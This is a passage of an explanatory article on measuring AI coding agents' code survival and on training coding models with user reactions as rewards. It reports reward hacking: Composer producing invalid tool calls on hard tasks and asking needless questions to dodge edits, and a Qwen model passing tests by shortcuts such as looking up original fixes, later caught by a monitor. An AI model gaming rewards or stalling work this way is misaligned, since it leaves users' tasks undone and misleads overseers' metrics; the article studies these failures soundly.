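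Studies of code survival need to treat rewriting and deletion separately. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes an error that can arise when researchers study only deletion. Suppose a project's records cover ten years, and somebody rewrites a line in its second year. Nobody can delete the original line after that, because it no longer exists. If the analysis still counts it as undeleted for the other eight years, code that people rewrite often will seem to be protected from deletion. If people had to rewrite more of the agents' code, a study that made this error could wrongly report that agents' code lasts longer.

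### The same lines in 88 analyses

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, November 2026) tested how much such choices matter. The researchers tracked 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source repositories. The pull requests date from before August 2025 and the tracking ran until the end of that year, so every line was followed for at least five months.

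*Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, used the same lines. It found that agents' code lasted longer than human code in the same repository if every pull request counted equally, but found no significant difference if every line counted equally. For the new study, the researchers systematically varied how they followed a line through later commits, which files they included, whether they counted lines, pull requests or blocks of consecutive lines, and whether edits such as renaming counted. They also compared agents' code with human code both across all the repositories and only within the same repository. Using these variations for two groups of agents gave 88 analyses.

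One group is Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers usually supervise. Their code lasted significantly longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses, showed no significant difference in 19, and changed significantly sooner in one. Shuffling the human and agent labels on the pull requests rarely produced so many results in one direction, so the pattern is probably real for these repositories. The pattern comes mainly from Copilot. At any given moment, people were about a third less likely to change Copilot's lines than human lines in the same projects.

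The other group contains only Devin, to which developers hand over whole tasks. The table shows the 22 analyses that compared Devin's code with human code across all repositories. The rows differ only in how uncertainty was calculated.

| Assumption about the data | Devin's code lasts longer | No significant difference | Devin's code changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line (or other unit) is independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
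| Lines in the same pull request may be related | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Lines in the same repository may be related | 1 | 18 | 3 |

The first assumption, that lines are independent, is wrong. When a project reformats its code, one commit can change hundreds of lines, and counting each as separate evidence makes the result look far more certain than it is. In the basic comparison, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.88 to 0.91 if lines are treated as independent. Allowing for correlation between lines in the same repository widens the interval to 0.43 to 1.89, which is nearly 50 times as wide on the logarithmic scale that these models use. By that measure, the 466,000 or so lines in the comparison held about as much information as 200 independent ones.

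The three "sooner" results in the last row are no more than would be expected by chance if the labels were shuffled. None of the 22 analyses found a difference between Devin's code and human code within the same repositories, but only 31 repositories contained both. The comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about threefold or more, so it doesn't show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code.

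The estimate also depends on which pull requests are included and how they are weighted. A single pull request to a project called pdfme contributed 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and people had changed only 4.8% of those lines. Excluding it raises the hazard ratio from 0.90 to 1.42. With it included, the ratio is 1.19 if each pull request counts equally and 1.56 if each block of lines does. Counting lines is better for estimating how much text a project will rewrite, while counting pull requests is better for estimating what usually happens to a contribution.

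Other measurement choices can create a false difference between human and agent code. Human pull requests contained nearly all of the third-party and automatically generated code, most of it in one bundled file that its project regenerates as a whole. Including such code raised the share of human lines that were later changed from 25.0% to 46.5%, which made agents' code look much longer-lived. The researchers also tried tracking lines by line number, but with this method, inserting a line near the top of a file can make everything below it look different. When they checked a sample by hand, only about 36% of the changes this method recorded had really happened, compared with about 99% for a method that follows each line when it moves.

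Comparing code within one project avoids some of these problems, but the results differ widely between projects. In weave, people changed 17% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93% of those written by humans. In mini-qr, they changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of the human ones, although the agents had written only 30 lines there. A company that measures survival in its own codebase may learn something about that codebase, but the figure may not hold elsewhere.

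### Three studies that seem to disagree

Earlier studies of merged code reached conclusions that seem hard to reconcile. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) found that human code lasted longer than code from any agent they examined. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found no significant difference overall but more bug fixes in agents' code. Sawada, Shirai and colleagues (2026) found that people most often changed agents' files to extend them. Rahman and colleagues summarised the three designs and tried a version of each on their own data.

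| Study | Unit | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | All lines added by a pull request's first commit | 3 days, 1 week and 3 weeks | Human commits more often kept all their lines; small differences |
| Xia and Miller | Line | Within May 2025 to May 2026 | Hazard ratio 1.11 for any change (not significant), 1.49 for bug fixes |
| Sawada and colleagues | File | Six months | People did about 83% of the maintenance of agents' files |

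Popescu and colleagues use the strictest test, in which a commit fails if any of its lines changes. Larger commits are therefore more likely to fail. If each line independently had a 99% chance of lasting three weeks, a 10-line commit would stay intact about 90% of the time and a 100-line commit about 37% of the time. Agents whose commits were larger than human ones would look worse even if their lines lasted just as long.

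The short period may matter too. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 88% to 89% of the agents' lines were untouched after 30 days, compared with 90% of the human lines. The order reversed between about day 45 and day 60, and for most of the following months a larger share of the agents' lines was untouched. A study that stops at three weeks can reach the opposite conclusion from one that runs for months, though these gaps are small compared with the uncertainty.

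At three weeks, 77% of Cursor's lines, 82% of Claude Code's and 89% of Devin's were untouched, compared with 92% of human lines, 93% of Codex's and 96% of Copilot's. So the data partly agree with Popescu and colleagues when all repositories are pooled. When Rahman and colleagues compared code only within the same repository, only Copilot's still differed significantly, and it lasted longer. Much of the apparent difference between agents may therefore come from where people use them. Xia and Miller had already compared code within repositories, and almost all the variation they found in how often code changed came from differences between projects. Using Xia and Miller's design, Rahman and colleagues got a hazard ratio of 0.92, also not significantly different from 1.

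Sawada and colleagues' 83% doesn't conflict with either result, because it measures who does the later work, not how soon it happens. Rahman and colleagues got 88% with the same design. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that the agent that wrote the code also made 69.6% of the follow-up fixes, but it counted only confirmed fixes within 30 days, whereas Sawada and colleagues counted every later commit to a file. These findings can all be true if people do most of the maintenance and agents do most of the quick repairs to their own work.

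The remaining result, Xia and Miller's finding about bug fixes, is the most worrying for anyone who maintains agents' code. To tell whether it holds, we need to know why someone made each change.

### What an edit can mean

The `same_customer` function from the earlier example compares two email addresses in one line, `return normalise_email(a) == normalise_email(b)`. Each of the four invented edits below replaces that line, so a survival study would record them all as the same event.

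| Why somebody changed the line | The new line |
|---|---|
| Bug fix: the function crashed if an address was missing | `return bool(a and b) and normalise_email(a) == normalise_email(b)` |
| New requirement: the shop now looks up each customer's latest address | `return latest_email(a) == latest_email(b)` |
| Rename: the project gave its helper a new name | `return clean_email(a) == clean_email(b)` |
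| Extension: another team wants to match phone numbers as well | `return normalise_contact(a) == normalise_contact(b)` |

Only the bug fix is evidence of a fault in the original. The new requirement and the rename are almost no evidence of its quality, and the extension suggests somebody found the function worth building on. Sawada and colleagues found that people most often changed agents' files to extend features and humans' files to fix bugs. If so, a high rate of edits to agents' files could be a good sign. But they inferred the reasons from the labels developers put at the start of commit messages, and developers often mix those labels up.

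Cosmetic edits are common enough to distort a comparison. In Rahman and colleagues' data, about 19% of changes to a line's content altered only spacing. They also separated structural changes from superficial ones, which affect only names, values or formatting. Of the changed lines they could classify, 14% of Devin's had only superficial changes, compared with 6% of human-written lines. In one project, a single commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines, and only 17 of those changes counted as structural. Ignoring superficial changes altered the size of the hazard ratios but never reversed a significant result.

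An early edit may also just continue the original work. When Devin changed its own merged code, it typically did so within three days. Rahman and colleagues read 20 of these commits and judged that 14 continued the original pull request, either by finishing the same feature or by adding to a series of similar changes. Copilot typically returned to its own code after six weeks, and they judged 14 of the 20 Copilot commits they read to be later maintenance.

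### Can software work out the reason?

Researchers can't read thousands of commits by hand, so they often classify them with keyword rules, such as labeling a commit a bug fix if its message contains "fix". The commit that restyled Devin's 128 lines had the message "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow", so the rules labeled it a bug fix. Two of the three language models that Rahman and colleagues tried classified it as an improvement to existing code. In their earlier study, a rule that searched for "auth", as in authentication, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to commit messages. This made agents' code seem to need far more preventive work than human code until the researchers corrected the error.

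To compare the methods, they labelled 618 commits by hand as fixing a defect, improving existing code, adding or adapting functions, or preventing future problems. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of commits on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of commits and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.67.

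| Labels compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Keyword rules and a person | 0.38 |
| Each of three language models and a person | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| Two people (on 100 of the commits) | 0.68 |

The language models did about as well as a second person could, even when they saw only the commit message and not the code. But two people with an agreement score of 0.68 still disagree about quite a few commits, so neither the human labels nor the models' labels can be taken as the true reasons. The models also shared many of their mistakes. When all three gave the same label, it matched the human one 86% of the time, compared with 54% when only two agreed. The models split on about 15% of the commits, few enough for a person to check in many studies.

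Under the keyword rules, people appeared to change Devin's code for different reasons than human code, but none of the language models' classifications confirmed this. After correcting for the models' errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about 24% of the commits that changed earlier code were defect fixes, whether supervised agents, Devin or people had written that code.

The 24% can't be compared directly with Xia and Miller's hazard ratio of 1.49 for bug fixes, because the 24% is a share of commits and the hazard ratio measures how soon individual lines receive a fix. Rahman and colleagues also calculated a hazard ratio for bug fixes from their own data. It was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models, and neither is significantly different from 1. I'd put more weight on 1.37 because the language models' labels are more reliable. It is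 close to Xia and Miller's figure but too uncertain to confirm it. The weakness of Rahman and colleagues' rules isn't a reason to dismiss Xia and Miller's result, since Xia and Miller's own classifier combined rules with a language model for unclear cases, and its agreement with human labels was 0.94 on 100 commits. Whether agents' code needs more bug fixes is still an open question.

### Code that nobody touches

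A line of code can survive because it works well, or because nobody uses it or has read it. One pull request to pdfme added 36,537 lines, and more than 95% of them were unchanged when the study ended. The repository's history can't show whether they lasted because the code was sound or because nobody had needed to look at it. To find out, researchers would need other evidence, such as whether the code runs in the finished product and whether anyone has opened the file.

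Survival can even favour code that a reviewer would send back. In the earlier example, the version of `same_customer` that duplicates the helper's logic became wrong when the shop changed its matching rule, although no line of either version changed. If the project then renames the helper, somebody has to edit the version that calls it, while the duplicate survives unchanged. A training reward based on survival would then favour the duplicate, even though it is wrong.

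Five months is also a short time in the life of a program. A study that short may miss a fault that appears only at the end of the financial year or when the number of users doubles. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* found that people delete half of lines within three years, if each line is tracked through its rewrites. A study of agents' code that ends after a few months therefore covers only the beginning of this process.

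Survival after merging also leaves out the code a project rejected. Suppose two agents each open 100 pull requests of equal size. A project merges 40 from the first agent, and 90% of their lines remain six months later. It merges 80 from the second, and 75% of their lines remain. The first agent has the higher survival rate, but the project kept the equivalent of 60 pull requests from the second agent and only 36 from the first.

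| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged, out of 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Share of merged lines that survive | 90% | 75% |
| Share of all proposed lines that survive | 36% | 60% |

The first agent has the better survival rate, although the project kept far more of the second agent's code. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their data. They followed only merged code, and projects reject agents' pull requests more often than humans', so the agents' code in the study had already passed a stricter selection. Their finding that supervised agents' code lasts at least as long as human code applies only to merged code.

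## What happens when programmers' reactions become the training reward?

Flaws in acceptance rate or the count of retained characters do limited harm while a company only monitors those measures. The flaws matter more once the company uses the measures to train a model, because reinforcement learning makes any behaviour that scores well more common, whether or not it helps the programmer. Reward hacking means raising the training score without serving the score's purpose. The unnecessary comments that GitHub's early completion model added were a mild case.

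### A reward for accepted suggestions

Cursor, the company behind the code editor of the same name, trains its completion model on its users' keystrokes. The model, Cursor Tab, predicts the programmer's next edit whenever she types a character or moves the cursor, and she presses the Tab key to accept. It handles over 400 million requests a day, so acceptances and rejections are plentiful. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the reward with three payoffs:

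$$R = \begin{cases} +0.75 & \text{if the programmer accepts the suggestion} \\ -0.25 & \text{if she rejects it} \\ 0 & \text{if the model shows nothing.} \end{cases}$$

If she would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The expected reward is above zero only when $p$, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows a suggestion only in those cases. Cursor can choose any other threshold $t$ by setting the reward to $1-t$ for an acceptance and $-t$ for a rejection, which makes the expected reward $p - t$. Mozannar and colleagues' rule for when a suggestion saves time also sets a threshold on the chance of acceptance, but theirs changes with how long the suggestion takes to check and how much typing it saves.

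The reward depends only on whether programmers accept a suggestion, not on whether they keep it. Suppose they accept one kind of suggestion 60% of the time and always delete it a minute later. Its average reward is $0.60 - 0.25 = 0.35$. Another kind, which they accept 50% of the time and always keep, has an average reward of 0.25. Training on these rewards would favour the code that programmers delete. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more, but Jain describes no term for later deletion.

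To train on the reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which rests on the equation

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) \cdot R(s,a)\big].$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is the model's action (showing a particular suggestion or showing nothing), and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model takes that action in that state. The gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which to adjust the model's internal numbers. The adjustment makes an accepted suggestion more likely next time and a rejected one less likely. In this simple form, showing nothing has a reward of zero, so it causes no adjustment. It still becomes more common as rejected suggestions become rarer, because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1.

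The equation holds only if the recorded actions came from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect fresh reactions. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours per step. Earlier completion tools separated generating suggestions from deciding whether to show them. In 2022, GitHub Copilot used a small separate model to score each opportunity for a suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid the suggestion if the score was under 15%. Cursor wanted the completion model itself to stop producing unwanted suggestions.

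### Fewer rejections, about as many acceptances

Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These are the company's own figures, without starting values or margins of error. If both changes are relative and the two models had the same number of opportunities, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) but rejected fewer. For instance, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and had a 25% acceptance rate, programmers accepted 250 and rejected 750. The new model would then have made 790 suggestions, of which programmers accepted 253 and rejected 537.

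That is a real benefit if each unwanted suggestion interrupts somebody, but readers could take "28% higher" to mean more than that. The benefit also doesn't depend on using acceptance as the reward. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes a similar product trained with a different reward. A large reasoning model grades each suggested edit for correctness and for how easy the change is to read on screen, and GitHub revises the grading criteria as it finds new kinds of unhelpful edit. It then tests each release on live users against the current version.

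| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub next edit suggestions, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub next edit suggestions, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub next edit suggestions, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, again assuming that the changes are relative. By this measure, GitHub's April release gave programmers the most additional help, even though its acceptance rate rose the least. But users complained that it suggested too much, so GitHub made the May release suggest less. The count of accepted suggestions doesn't include that annoyance, so it is incomplete, as is the acceptance rate, which ignores suggestions that were never shown.

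No single threshold suits everybody. Some developers told GitHub that the model was too eager, while others wanted it to act sooner. In interviews for Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, users described the same completion model as "too aggressive" and "not bold enough". Cognition responded by letting each user choose how aggressive the completions should be, which in Cursor's example would mean letting the programmer choose $t$. Cognition also changed the training target, trying to increase the amount of code in each suggestion while holding the acceptance rate and the frequency of suggestions constant. It reports an average gain of 54% in characters per prediction. None of that gain can come from suggesting less often, but the figure, like Cursor's, is reported by the company selling the product.

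### Why acceptance favours short suggestions

Mozannar and colleagues identified a problem with using acceptance as a reward, even when the model always shows a suggestion. A long suggestion has more places for an error, so a programmer is more likely to accept its first line than all of it. A model rewarded only for acceptances would therefore do best by offering code in small pieces.

Suppose each line of a five-line suggestion has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, and the programmer accepts only if every line she sees is right. She accepts all five lines together with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. Under Cursor's illustrative reward, the average reward is 0.34 for that suggestion and 0.65 for a single line. Offering the five lines one after another would therefore give an average total of $5 \times 0.65 = 3.25$, nearly ten times as much as offering them together,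 but the programmer would have to stop, read and press a key up to five times.

To test for this bias, the researchers trained a model on the Copilot records of 535 programmers to predict acceptance from the code and the suggestion. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, it ranked the accepted one higher about 70% of the time. They then took the known correct solutions to the 164 problems in HumanEval and cut each one off at every possible point. For the line `return np.mean(x)`, the candidates would range from `return` alone to the complete line. Every candidate was correct up to where it stopped, so the full solution was always the most useful.

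When the prompt contained only the problem description, the completion with the highest predicted acceptance could be any length. But when it also included the first one to three lines of the solution, as it would for somebody already writing the function, that completion ended within the first fifth of the solution on more than 60 of the 164 problems, and on at least 40 it was only the first token. A product that generated several candidates and displayed the highest-scoring one would often have offered a single word.

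This supports the proposed mechanism, but the evidence is more limited than later citations tend to suggest. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) cites the work as finding that optimising the acceptance rate produces shorter and typically less useful suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues used a predictor of acceptance to choose between pieces of finished solutions, rather than training a code model on acceptance. The predictor had learned only from suggestions Copilot had shown, which may have been short to begin with, and the way it represented code may also have favoured fragments. GitHub, which has far more data, reached a similar conclusion about the original Copilot, and this provides some independent support.

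Counting the size of a suggestion, as Cursor does, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the reward in the example is multiplied by the number of lines, the five-line suggestion earns 1.70, more than the 0.65 for a single line. But five single-line suggestions in a row would still earn 3.25 in total. Whether training favours long or short suggestions then depends on whether it credits each suggestion with the rewards of those that follow. Rewarding size also brings back the incentive to pad.

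Rejections are ambiguous, and collecting more data doesn't fix that. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* separates two reasons for them: the model could not produce good code in that context, or the programmer did not want a suggestion at that moment. The penalty is −0.25 in both cases, so if a programmer rejects good code because she is thinking about something else, training makes that code less likely to appear the next time.

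### Composer learns from its users

A company can measure more from an agent's work than from a keystroke. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described how Cursor had begun to train its coding agent, Composer, on live use. Until then, Cursor had trained Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but the programmer directing the agent is much harder to simulate, and any simulated programmer introduces errors. Training on real sessions avoids the need to simulate one.

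At the start of each cycle, Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version of Composer. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, adjusts the model, and tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to catch anything that has become worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so several versions can appear in a day. The reward is noisy and each update needs a large batch of sessions, so this method is feasible only for a product with very many users.

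Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users and reported three changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

The first two correspond to code survival and to the corrections that users type into the chat, and both improved slightly. The post gives no starting values, sample sizes or margins of error, and it doesn't define how long an edit must last to count as persisting. Survival can rise because users check less, and complaints can fall because users leave sooner, as Chen and colleagues suspected of the people who got GPT-5. The reduced delay would please users even if the code were no better.

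Composer calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command, and some of these calls are invalid. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor originally threw examples with invalid calls out of the training data, which meant that a session containing one could never receive a negative reward. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Training could encourage broken tool calls without ever rewarding them, probably for the same reason it encouraged Cursor Tab's silence. On a hard task, most of what the model tries is penalized and becomes less likely, so whatever escapes the penalty becomes more likely. Discarding the broken calls would also have made the company's own figures look better. If an agent succeeds on 70 of 100 tasks at +1 each and fails on 30 at −1 each, its average reward is 0.4. If it instead breaks a tool call on each of those 30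 and the company discards them, the average over the remaining 70 is 1.0, although the 30 tasks are still not done. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

The second case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

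Needless questions can even improve the first measure in the table. Suppose an agent gets 80 easy requests, where 90% of its edits persist, and 20 hard ones, where only 30% do. If it attempts all of them, 78 of its 100 edits persist, a rate of 78%. If it answers every hard request with a question instead, 72 of its 80 edits persist, so the rate rises to 90% even though fewer edits last. Cursor doesn't report whether its live comparison came before or after it corrected the reward.

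Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users want their work done and will object. They add that if the reward truly captured what users want, raising it would by definition make the model better. In both of Cursor's examples, however, the reward didn't reflect real users' objections, so it rose for behaviour that didn't help them. Live use still gives a company more chances to notice such behaviour than a benchmark, which would have recorded only the higher score.

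### When doing nothing scores zero

Cursor has not published Composer's reward function, but its illustrative reward for Cursor Tab shows how the second failure can arise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that acting has a 20% chance of success and doing nothing scores zero. The expected reward for acting is then $0.20 - 0.25 = -0.05$.

For autocomplete, we assume an accepted suggestion saves 40 seconds of typing and every suggestion takes ten seconds to check. For an agent, we assume finishing the task saves the user an hour, a failed attempt takes her ten minutes to read and undo, and a needless question takes two minutes of her time without advancing the work.

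| Choice | Reward | Value to the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete shows the suggestion | −0.05 | $0.2 \times 40 - 10 = -2$ seconds |
| Autocomplete shows nothing | 0 | 0 seconds |
| Agent attempts the task | −0.05 | $0.2 \times 60 - 0.8 \times 10 = +4$ minutes |
| Agent asks a needless question | 0 | −2 minutes |

With autocomplete, the reward matches the programmer's interests. She hasn't asked for anything, so she loses nothing if no suggestion appears, and zero is the right reward in that case.

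If the agent does nothing, the user doesn't get what she asked for. An attempt with a one in five chance of success would still be worthwhile for her, because success helps her much more than failure hurts her, but the agent scores better by asking a question. Once she answers, the agent faces the same choice with the same payoffs, so it scores best by asking another. After five needless questions, she has lost ten minutes and the agent's score is still zero.

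Giving needless questions a negative payoff would correct this. With these numbers, an attempt is better for the user than a needless question whenever the chance of success is above about 11%. The agent would have the same threshold if a needless question scored about −0.14, since $0.11 - 0.25 = -0.14$.

The reward for a useful question has to include what happens afterwards. Suppose the user's answer would raise the chance of success from 20% to 60%. Asking and then attempting the task is worth 30 minutes to her on average, after subtracting the two minutes she spends answering. The reward for the two turns together is $-0.14 + 0.35 = 0.21$, compared with −0.05 for attempting the task without asking. But if training scores each turn separately, the question gets only −0.14, and the agent learns not to ask. *CollabLLM* accounted for later turns by simulating the conversation two turns ahead,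 whereas in live use the company has to wait for the user to respond.

Users now usually respond within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect that to change as agents work for hours in the background. Reactions will then be rarer but more informative, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work. But it will be harder to tell from them which of the agent's many steps was at fault. For Composer 2.5, Cursor has since added written hints about individual turns, which it used to correct behaviour ranging from coding style to communication.

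### Learning from what users write

Most users never click a button to rate a response, but they do reply. For *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), the Qwen Team collected 125,528 conversations between a coding assistant and senior software engineers at Alibaba doing their daily work. A language model, Qwen-Plus, labelled each user message as positive, negative or neutral toward what the assistant had just done. It had to cite the words that justified the label and choose neutral in unclear cases.

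Excluding each conversation's opening request, 3.5% of turns were positive, 20.0% negative and 76.6% neutral. Satisfied users tend to move straight on to the next request, which the labelling rules don't count as approval, so much of the assistant's good work received no positive label. Baumann and colleagues found users pushing back in 46% of turns, more than twice the share labelled negative here. The instruction to prefer neutral may explain part of the difference.

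The model also chose one main reason for each negative reaction.

| Reason | Share of negative turns | Example from the conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Error in carrying out the request | 56.6% | A limit on an element's height has no effect |
| Misunderstanding | 21.1% | The assistant changes a button in a list instead of one in a pop-up |
| Omission | 8.9% | Users can't edit or delete some of the students in a program |
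| Doing more than the user asked | 6.3% | The assistant changes colours without permission |
| Inefficiency | 4.9% | An installation runs for half an hour with no response |
| Communication | 2.1% | The user can't follow the analysis |

Some of these messages describe problems that hidden tests don't check for. One engineer asked, "Why isn't the syncToBOrder method being used? I wrote it specifically for this". But the categories don't include duplicated code, poor naming or missing documentation, and more than half of the complaints were about code that did not work. The shares of the smaller categories may be too low, because the rules assigned a message that fitted several categories to the one highest in the table.

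The Qwen Team checked the labels in two ways. On average, 60.8% of turns were labelled negative in conversations that failed, compared with 7.6% in those that succeeded, and 98.9% of users' judgements were rated reasonable. But the same language model produced both the labels and the verdicts used to check them, so neither check shows that a person would have agreed.

### Pushing the model away from rejected work

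The obvious way to use such labels is to train the model to imitate the recorded conversations but give less weight to responses that users disliked. The Qwen Team tried several weights and averaged the results over three versions of SWE-bench. Plain imitation, which gives every response full weight, scored 41.8%. A weight of 0.8 on disliked responses raised the score to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and leaving those responses out gave 37.2%. Disliked responses evidently still contain a good deal of competent work that the model can learn from. The scores don't rise or fall steadily as the weight changes, so chance probably played a part too.

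Weights of this kind can only make the model imitate a bad response less. To push it away from one, the team adapted KTO, a training method that learns from separate good and bad examples rather than from matched pairs. Its version, Span-KTO, treats everything the assistant did in response to one user message as a unit, or span. For each span $S$ it measures how much more likely the model in training is to produce that text than the model it started from:

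$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}.$$

Here $y_t$ is a token of the response, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives it after the preceding text, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's probability. Span-KTO compares $r(S)$ with $z$, a running average over all the spans, and minimises

$$\ell(S) = \begin{cases} -\sigma\big(\beta\,(r(S) - z)\big) & \text{if the user's reaction was positive} \\ -\sigma\big(\beta\,(z - r(S))\big) & \text{if it was negative.} \end{cases}$$

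As in *SWEET-RL*, $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Minimising the expression makes responses that pleased the user more likely than average and those that displeased her less likely. The model imitates the neutral responses.

Span-KTO scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation of the same conversations. The gain was 7.8 points on the multilingual version of SWE-bench, and the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1% on Aone-bench, an internal software-engineering benchmark. On OctoBench, which measures how well an agent follows the instructions of the software it runs in, the score rose from 62.3% to 67.4%, but the simple weighting scored 67.0%.

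These gains are substantial but depend on careful tuning. Doubling $\beta$ from its best value cut the average gain on the three SWE-bench versions from about 6 points to 2. The larger limitation is that hidden tests determine the SWE-bench scores, so the experiment shows only that training on users' complaints can help a model pass more tests. That makes sense, since most of the complaints were about code that didn't work. None of the engineers tried the new model for the study, so we don't know whether they would have accepted more of its code or had less to correct.

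The team came closest to that question by having an AI agent grade the models' behaviour on SWE-bench Verified from 0 to 4 in the six categories of complaint. On tasks that the models solved, Span-KTO improved the grades by only 0.5% to 6.8%. On tasks they failed, it improved efficiency by 34.5% and communication by 26.5%, which suggests that the models wasted less effort and explained their difficulties better. Hidden tests would score a failed task zero with or without Span-KTO. A user would probably care about the difference, but the grades come from a model, not from users.

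### One model of the user, or the users themselves?

The Qwen Team chose not to train a second model to predict users' reactions and use its predictions as the reward, though many companies would. Such a reward model can score any number of new attempts without waiting for users to react. But the team objects that it reduces users' widely varying wishes to one fixed approximation, and that a coding model in training will learn to exploit the approximation's errors.

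Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, use the approach that the Qwen Team rejected. Several of them work on OpenHands, where only about one session in twenty got a rating. Their critic learns to predict the user's feedback in the few sessions that have some. It also learns to predict 24 features of the agent's behaviour that can be read from the record of any session, so it can be trained on sessions without feedback too.

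When the critic chose the best of eight attempts at a SWE-bench task, the success rate was 15.9 points higher than with a random choice, counting only cases where reranking could make a difference. Using the critic to decide when to stop trying gave a gain of 17.7 points with 83% fewer attempts. The critic also helped to select training examples. These results don't resolve the Qwen Team's objection, because choosing among finished attempts puts much less pressure on a critic than thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning in which the coding model adapts to its scores. Success on this benchmark is also, once again, determined by hidden tests.

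### Tests, judges and people compared

*The Verification Horizon* compares sources of reward on three qualities. A reward is scalable if a company can produce it cheaply in the quantities needed for training. It is faithful if it reflects what the user wanted rather than a narrow substitute. It is robust if it stays faithful across varied inputs and as the model gets better at exploiting it. The Qwen Team believes that most existing sources have only two of the three.

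| Source of reward | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of what the user wants | Relatively |
| A language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model learns to exploit it |
| Review by human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

The entries are broad judgements, and the team's own experiments qualify the one about the robustness of tests, which held only when the team also monitored how the model passed them. When the team trained a Qwen model on hidden tests without further safeguards, an average of 28.6% of the model's attempts on three versions of SWE-bench passed using a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the original fix online. The team then added a monitor that checked each attempt's commands and network use and reduced the reward for shortcuts. The share of attempts that passed using a shortcut fell to 0.6%, and the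 share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

The rating for human experts applies to careful review, which He and colleagues found each person could do only a few times a month. Users' everyday reactions are much more plentiful, and the Qwen Team hopes they can provide all three qualities. The team calls users the most faithful judges of whether an assistant did what they wanted, and considers them relatively robust because they judge the work by whether it is useful to them.

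Different reactions probably deserve different ratings. Acceptances are the easiest to collect at scale, but a programmer may decide to accept code in seconds, and a model can raise its acceptance rate by offering less. Written complaints reflect what users think more accurately, but only users who care enough will write them. Persistence, or how much accepted code stays in place, takes later decisions into account, but it also rises when nobody looks at the code.

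Cursor's experience suggests that a reward's robustness depends less on the programmers than on the software that turns their reactions into numbers. Composer's users presumably disliked broken tool calls and pointless questions, but neither produced a negative reward, the first because of a rule about which examples to discard and the second because of how the reward handled edits that were never made. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays reliable as a model improves, so developers have to keep revising it. They need to track something besides the reward to know when to revise it. Cursor found the pointless questions because it was also tracking how often Composer edited any code.

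## Can a judge model or a simulated programmer apply the missing criteria?

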